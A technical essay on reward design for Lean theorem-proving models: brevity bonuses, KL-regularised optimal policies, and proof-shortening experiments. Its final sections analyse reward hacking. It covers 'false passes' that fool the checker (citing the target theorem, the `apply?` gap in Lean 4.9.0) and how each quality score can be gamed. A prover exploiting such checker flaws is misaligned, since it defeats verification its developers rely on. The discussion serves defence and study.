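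Shorter reasoning also lets a user make more attempts with the same compute. Suppose halving the length of each attempt lowers the success rate on a theorem from 2% to 1.2%. The user can then make 200 short attempts instead of 100 long ones, which raises the chance of finding a proof from 87% to 91%. But if the theorem needs more reasoning than the shorter attempts allow, the success rate falls to 0 and extra attempts don't help.

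## Which correct proof the bonus selects

When a model can prove a theorem in several ways, the binary reward scores all the correct proofs equally. A gated bonus scores some higher than others, and when training includes a KL penalty, a short formula gives how strongly the model should favor them.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Suppose each text y earns a reward r(y). Training with a KL penalty then tries to maximise

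Σ π(y) r(y) − τ Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where both sums run over all texts, π₀ is the reference model and τ is the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = τ log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + τ log Z.

Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

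τ log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. Dymetman (2026) gives this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Todorov and Kappen found the exponential form in control theory in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

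For two proofs y₁ and y₂, Z cancels and the odds between them are

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) · exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂))/τ].

The binary reward is the same for any two verified proofs, so the last factor is 1 and the odds between them are the same as in the reference model. As τ shrinks towards 0, the best policy approaches the reference model with its failures removed.

Under the gated bonus, the rewards of two verified proofs differ by β(b₁ − b₂), so the bonus multiplies their odds by

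exp[β(b₁ − b₂)/τ].

With β = 0.1, τ = 0.05 and a score difference of 1, the factor is e², or about 7.4. If the reference model writes the two proofs equally often, the best policy writes the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. The table gives the factor for other settings.

| β | τ | Difference of 0.1 | Difference of 0.3 | Difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
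| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.22 | 1.82 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.65 | 4.5 | 148 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.7 | 20 | 22,026 |

Only the ratio β/τ matters here, so the bonus weight β alone gives little indication of how strongly the model will prefer short proofs. He and colleagues used KL strengths τ from 0.02 to 0.10. With β = 0.1 and a difference of 1, the factor falls from 148 to 2.7 over that range.

The factor multiplies the reference model's odds of writing the short proof, so the final share of short proofs still depends on how often that model writes them. If the reference model writes the short proof in only 1% of its successes, a factor of 7.4 raises that share to about 7%. Raising it to half would take a factor of 99, which requires β ≈ 0.23 at τ = 0.05.

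Some training recipes periodically replace the reference model with the current one, so each round starts from the odds the previous round produced. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds, each trained to its optimum, have the same effect as dividing τ by k. A factor of 7.4 per round compounds to about 400 after three rounds.

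Without a KL penalty, the best policy writes only the highest-scoring verified proofs, however small β is.

### A bonus and a penalty of the same size

A gated bonus of 0.1 and a gated penalty of 0.1 shift the odds between verified proofs by the same factor, but the bonus raises the success rate while the penalty lowers it. Suppose the reference model fails on 99% of its attempts at a theorem, writes a short proof (b = 1) on 0.5% and writes a long one (b = 0) on the other 0.5%. At τ = 0.2, the best policies are as follows.

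| Reward | Short proof | Long proof | All verified proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, V | 30.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| Bonus, V(1 + 0.1b) | 41.4% | 25.1% | 66.5% |
| Penalty, V(1 − 0.1c) | 34.0% | 20.6% | 54.6% |

Short proofs make up 62% of the successes under both the bonus and the penalty. The bonus widens the reward gap between success and failure, which moves the best policy further from the reference model, while the penalty narrows the gap. A designer comparing the two might attribute a difference in success rate to brevity, when the cause is the overall size of the reward. A penalty of weight 1/11 with τ reduced to 0.18 would reproduce the bonus row exactly.

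At τ = 0.05, the formula puts nearly all the probability on verified proofs in all three cases. Real training stops far short of that, so the formula predicts the direction of the effects more reliably than the final success rates. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes how much the bonus counts.

A network may be unable to represent π*. Dymetman gives an example with five possible texts, three of them valid. One policy is valid 93% of the time and keeps the reference odds among the valid texts. Another is valid 98% of the time but writes the same text on 88% of its attempts. If these are the only options, the second policy is better under the objective once τ falls below about 0.06, even though the reward is binary. A policy can therefore concentrate somewhat on one proof even without a bonus.

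### Three quality bonuses in Lean

An experiment in the appendix of *Leanabell-Prover-V2* compares rewarding success alone with adding gated bonuses for quality. The reward is

- R_failed for a failed attempt
- R_success + λ₁ · (tactic count) + λ₂ · (automation level) + λ₃ · (state change) for a verified proof.

The automation level is the average "power" of the proof's tactics. Each tactic's power comes from a fixed list, in which tactics such as `ring`, `simp` and `linarith` rank highly. The state-change score is the fraction of open goals that a tactic removes. A tactic that closes every goal scores 1, and one that leaves the number of goals unchanged or increases it scores 0.

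The team trained Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B on about 3,800 theorems that the model had proved in between one-eighth and one-half of its attempts. Each bonus run used one of the three scores with a weight of 1. The table gives results on miniF2F-test with 32 attempts per theorem.

| Reward in training | Solved | Theorems out of 244 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.1% | 154 |
| Success only | 68.4% | 167 |
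| Success and tactic count | 69.2% | 169 |
| Success and automation level | 68.0% | 166 |
| Success and state change | 67.2% | 164 |

The bonuses changed the result by +2, −1 and −3 theorems, which is too little to rank the scores. In the same paper's benchmark table, repeated tests of other provers with 32 attempts had standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, not counting variation between training runs. The model trained on success alone also reached 69.2% when it could revise its proof after Lean's feedback up to three times instead of once.

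The best result is also hard to interpret because the printed formula contradicts the text, which says that fewer tactics often mean a more elegant proof. The formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, so longer proofs earn more. In a group with four failures that earn 0 and four verified proofs with 5, 10, 20 and 40 tactics, the verified proofs earn 6, 11, 21 and 41. The group's mean reward is 9.9, so the shortest verified proof gets a negative advantage.

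With an unscaled count, a policy can also earn more by writing longer proofs than by succeeding more often. A policy that succeeds on 10% of its attempts with 30-tactic proofs earns 0.1 × 31 = 3.1 on average, while one that always succeeds with 2 tactics earns 3. Reversing the sign would not fix this, because a three-tactic proof would then earn −2, less than a failure that earns 0 or −1. The team may have scaled the count and reversed its sign in the code. Proof lengths from the trained models would help show whether they did, but the appendix reports only success rates.

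The automation level is an average, so a model can raise it by adding powerful tactics that the proof does not need. The state-change score gives no credit for introducing an intermediate lemma, which opens a new goal, or for a rewrite that prepares the next step. This discourages the structure that makes long proofs manageable. That might explain why the state-change score did worst, but a difference of three theorems is too small to tell.

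### Training a model to shorten proofs

For an original proof of length |x| and a rewrite of length |y|, Gu and colleagues give their proof-shortening model a reward of

(|x| − |y|)/|x|

if the rewrite is valid and no longer than the original, and 0 otherwise. The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which must be a slip, since every successful shortening would then earn less than an invalid rewrite.

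This reward gives nothing for a correct proof that is no shorter than the original, so it favours risk. A rewrite with a 60% chance of halving the proof gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, while a certain cut of 20% gets 0.20. The risky rewrite is the right choice for a user who keeps the original when the rewrite fails, since the expected length is 70% of the original instead of 80%. For a prover trained on the gated bonus V(1 + βb), where b is the fraction saved, the risky rewrite has the higher expected reward only if β exceeds 4.

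The team compared reinforcement learning with expert iteration. In each round of expert iteration, the model produced four rewrites of every proof, and the team fine-tuned it on the shortest valid rewrites that cut the proof's length by at least 20%. The table shows the average reduction in length from a single rewrite and from the best of 32. The proofs came from Goedel-Prover-V2, after a simple program had removed tactics that did nothing.

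| Training | miniF2F, one rewrite | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one rewrite | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of expert iteration | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Three rounds of expert iteration | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning on the test proofs | 72.5% | 73.4% | 23.8% | 24.2% |

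Reinforcement learning made single rewrites much better, but the best of 32 rewrites was worse than after three rounds of expert iteration. Gu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of diversity. Compared with the model from which reinforcement learning actually started, best-of-32 results were worse only on PutnamBench, where the reduction fell from 24.7% to 21.1%. On miniF2F, the reduction rose slightly.

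The reward helps explain the pattern because it measures the average rewrite, not the best of several. Suppose a rewriting method has a 5% chance of cutting a proof by 80%. Its average reward is only 0.04, less than the 0.20 for a method that always cuts 20%. But a user who samples it 32 times has an 81% chance of getting the large cut, for an expected saving of 64%. Gu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so nothing stopped training from eliminating such rare rewrites.

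They therefore used the model from expert iteration for their largest reductions. They sampled many rewrites, kept the shortest valid one and repeated the process eight times. This cut the average proof from 334 to 75 tokens on miniF2F and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench.

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model separately on a set of proofs averaging 147 tokens and on shortened versions averaging 85. The model trained on the shortened proofs did about 2% better on miniF2F. The experiment is small, but it suggests that training on shorter proofs can help a later prover even if a brevity bonus would not help the current one.

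### Short proofs that check slowly

Most of the shortened proofs also ran faster. On miniF2F, 114 of 194 sped up by more than 10%, and 56 by more than 50%. Deleting useless steps shortens both the proof and the time needed to check it. In one olympiad inequality, removing most of the hints from a call to `nlinarith` cut the checking time from 5.6 to 1.2 seconds.

Some proofs became much slower when shortened. One theorem says that two positive whole numbers with greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112 add up to at least 72. The original proof assumes the sum is smaller, which limits both numbers to 71 or less. It tries a fast arithmetic tactic on each of the 71 values of the first number, which rules out 69 of them, and then tries values of the second number only for the remaining two. The shortened proof omits the fast tactic and checks every pair, which raised the running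 time from 4.9 to 74.6 seconds. In another case, a proof that expands a long sum term by term took 10.8 seconds instead of 0.9.

*Lean Refactor* measured the same conflict on a larger scale, using a system that guides an unmodified language model with a library of rewriting strategies. The table gives the average change in checking time after shortening.

| Method | miniF2F, relative | miniF2F, seconds per proof | PutnamBench, relative | PutnamBench, seconds per proof |
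|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened proofs from Gu and colleagues | +13% | −1.0 | −21% | −8.2 |
| *Lean Refactor*, aiming for length | +104% | −1.5 | −37% | −9.0 |
| *Lean Refactor*, aiming for speed | −30% | −3.1 | −43% | −10.0 |

On miniF2F, optimizing for shorter proofs doubled the average relative checking time but reduced the average absolute time by 1.5 seconds per proof. Both figures can be right because a few quick proofs became many times slower, which greatly raises the average percentage but adds few seconds. On the longer PutnamBench proofs, length and speed mostly improved together. A length bonus is therefore riskiest for easy theorems, where one slow tactic can replace a short argument.

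Gu and colleagues repeated the shortening process with the same model, but selected the rewrite at each step by heartbeats instead of length. On miniF2F, 138 proofs sped up by more than 10%, and the slow brute-force proofs disappeared. The average proof still became 81% shorter, compared with 88% when they selected for length. These results support using heartbeats to score efficiency, since most of the reduction in length remained. The experiment does not show what would happen if heartbeats were part of a training reward.

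### Choosing what to score

Each of the available scores rewards something other than quality.

| Score | What raises it | How a poor proof can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Fewer tokens or tactics | It hands the work to a slow tactic |
| Heartbeats | Less checking work | It spells out every step at length |
| Automation level | More powerful tactics on average | It adds powerful tactics it does not need |
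| Named lemmas | Fewer lemmas cited by name | It lets `simp` find the lemmas unseen |
| Modularity | More separately proved claims | It splits off claims nobody would reuse |
| Readability, judged by a model | A higher rating | It imitates the surface features the judge likes |

Researchers disagree about whether powerful automation makes a proof better. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* treats it as a sign of sophistication, while Gu and colleagues list unnecessarily strong automation among the faults of machine-written proofs. A bonus for automation would encourage what Gu and colleagues try to remove.

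Even a proof's length depends on how designers count it. Gu and colleagues ignore comments and count a long name as one token, so a prover can't improve its score by deleting explanations or using cryptic names. If designers count tactics instead, a call to `nlinarith` with twenty hints is as short as a call with none.

The named-lemma and modularity scores come from *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026), a successor to a system for rewriting Lean proofs. Ahuja and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately for length, named lemmas and modularity, using pairs of rewrites in which the preferred one compiled and scored higher. Experts in formal mathematics helped choose the scores, but Ahuja and colleagues call them proxies and did not test whether library maintainers prefer the results.

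For named lemmas, training raised the share of theorems with a valid, improved rewrite from 3.7% to 10.6%, but the share with any valid rewrite fell from 75.4% to 46.4%. Ahuja and colleagues see a general tension here between ambitious rewriting and validity. The effect on validity evidently depends on the quality being rewarded, since the share of valid rewrites rose from 61.7% to 68.2% in the best round for length and from 57.0% to 57.9% for modularity.

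Shorter proofs may also be easier to maintain, because they have fewer places where a later version of Lean could break them. *Lean Refactor* tested this on 194 miniF2F proofs written for Lean 4.19. In Lean 4.29, 140 of the original proofs still compiled, compared with 161 of the versions shortened by Gu and colleagues' model and 166 of those shortened by *Lean Refactor*. On PutnamBench, however, the original proofs were more likely to still compile than the shortened ones.

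One response is to combine several scores. Lean Refactor Arena, a 2026 competition on 60 existing proofs, averages the percentage saved in length, the percentage saved in heartbeats and the percentage of required Lean versions in which the proof compiles. A proof that fails in the main version scores 0. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) describes the entry that won the competition's open-source track. An openly available model proposed rewrites, and the surrounding program kept a rewrite only if it passed in every required version and improved the combined score. The entry averaged 82.2 out of 100. Since all its proofs passed in every version, its savings in length and heartbeats must have averaged about 73%.

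This did not require training the model. A team that already has verified proofs may find it simpler to improve several qualities by searching for better proofs than by adding a bonus to the prover's reward.

The competition's formula would need changes before it could serve as a training reward, because its heartbeat term has no lower limit. If the proof that slowed from 4.9 to 74.6 seconds used heartbeats in proportion to its time, that term would be about −1,430, and the total would be far below the 0 that a failed proof receives. The competition entry avoids this problem by keeping the best proof found so far, but a prover trained on the formula would learn to avoid correct proofs like this one. Each term therefore needs limits that satisfy the floor condition.

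Many designers want to reward readability, but it is the hardest to score reliably. By the odds formula, if a judge overrates a proof by 0.5 at β = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, the best policy writes that proof 2.7 times as often as it should, relative to a correctly rated one. Heartbeats measure something narrower but leave little room for such errors, and they are the better choice when the aim is faster checking. For proofs that people can read, a small length bonus seems a reasonable start, provided that people also read samples of the model's proofs.

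### Why a flawed checker matters more

A false pass is an attempt that the checking procedure accepts although it does not prove the intended theorem. It receives the same binary reward as a genuine proof, but usually receives more under a brevity bonus.

Suppose the model produces a genuine 200-token proof of a theorem on half its attempts and a 5-token false pass once in 10,000 attempts. With the brevity score b = 1 − length/200, the genuine proof scores 0 and the false pass 0.975. Under the binary reward with a KL penalty, the best policy keeps the odds of a false pass against a genuine proof at 1 to 5,000. With a bonus weight of β = 0.1 and a KL coefficient of τ = 0.05, the bonus multiplies those odds by 7, to about 1 to 700. If the team replaces the reference model with the newly trained one after each round, three rounds bring the odds to about 1 to 14.

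Without a KL penalty, the false pass becomes the unique best answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same danger for learned rewards, where training without the penalty can collapse onto a few outputs that score highly because of errors in the reward. A small bonus weight β offers little protection under standard GRPO, because β cancels whenever every attempt in a group passes.

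The binary reward also encourages false passes on theorems the model rarely proves, because a trick is more likely to pass than a legitimate attempt. A brevity bonus extends this incentive to theorems the model can already prove. A speed bonus does the same if the trick skips the slow part of the check.

The methods that protect the success rate do not guard against false passes. The floor condition, strict priority and the gate all rely on the checker's verdict V, and V = 1 for a false proof that the checker accepts. Shortening proofs afterwards has the same problem, because the system would replace a correct proof with a shorter false one that passes.

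When a model rewrites the proof of a library theorem, the shortest valid proof may just cite that theorem. The kernel correctly accepts this because the theorem has already been proved, but the rewrite would be useless as a replacement. The program used by Milikic and colleagues rejects a check if the preceding code already defines the target theorem. It also confirms that the statement is unchanged and keeps its record of passing checks where the model cannot edit it.

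Software bugs create similar loopholes. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* used Lean 4.9.0, the version in which `apply?` could leave a hidden gap in a proof that compiled. A one-line proof ending in `apply?` would earn a large bonus for using few tactics, so a team using that version needs to check the proof's axioms before it awards the bonus. Before shortening the Seed-Prover proofs, Gu and colleagues replaced each call to `apply?` or `exact?` with the proof that the call had found.

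A brevity bonus makes false passes easier to find, since they should be concentrated among the shortest accepted proofs. A team that inspects those first, especially on theorems where proof length has suddenly dropped, is more likely to find a flaw before training spreads it.
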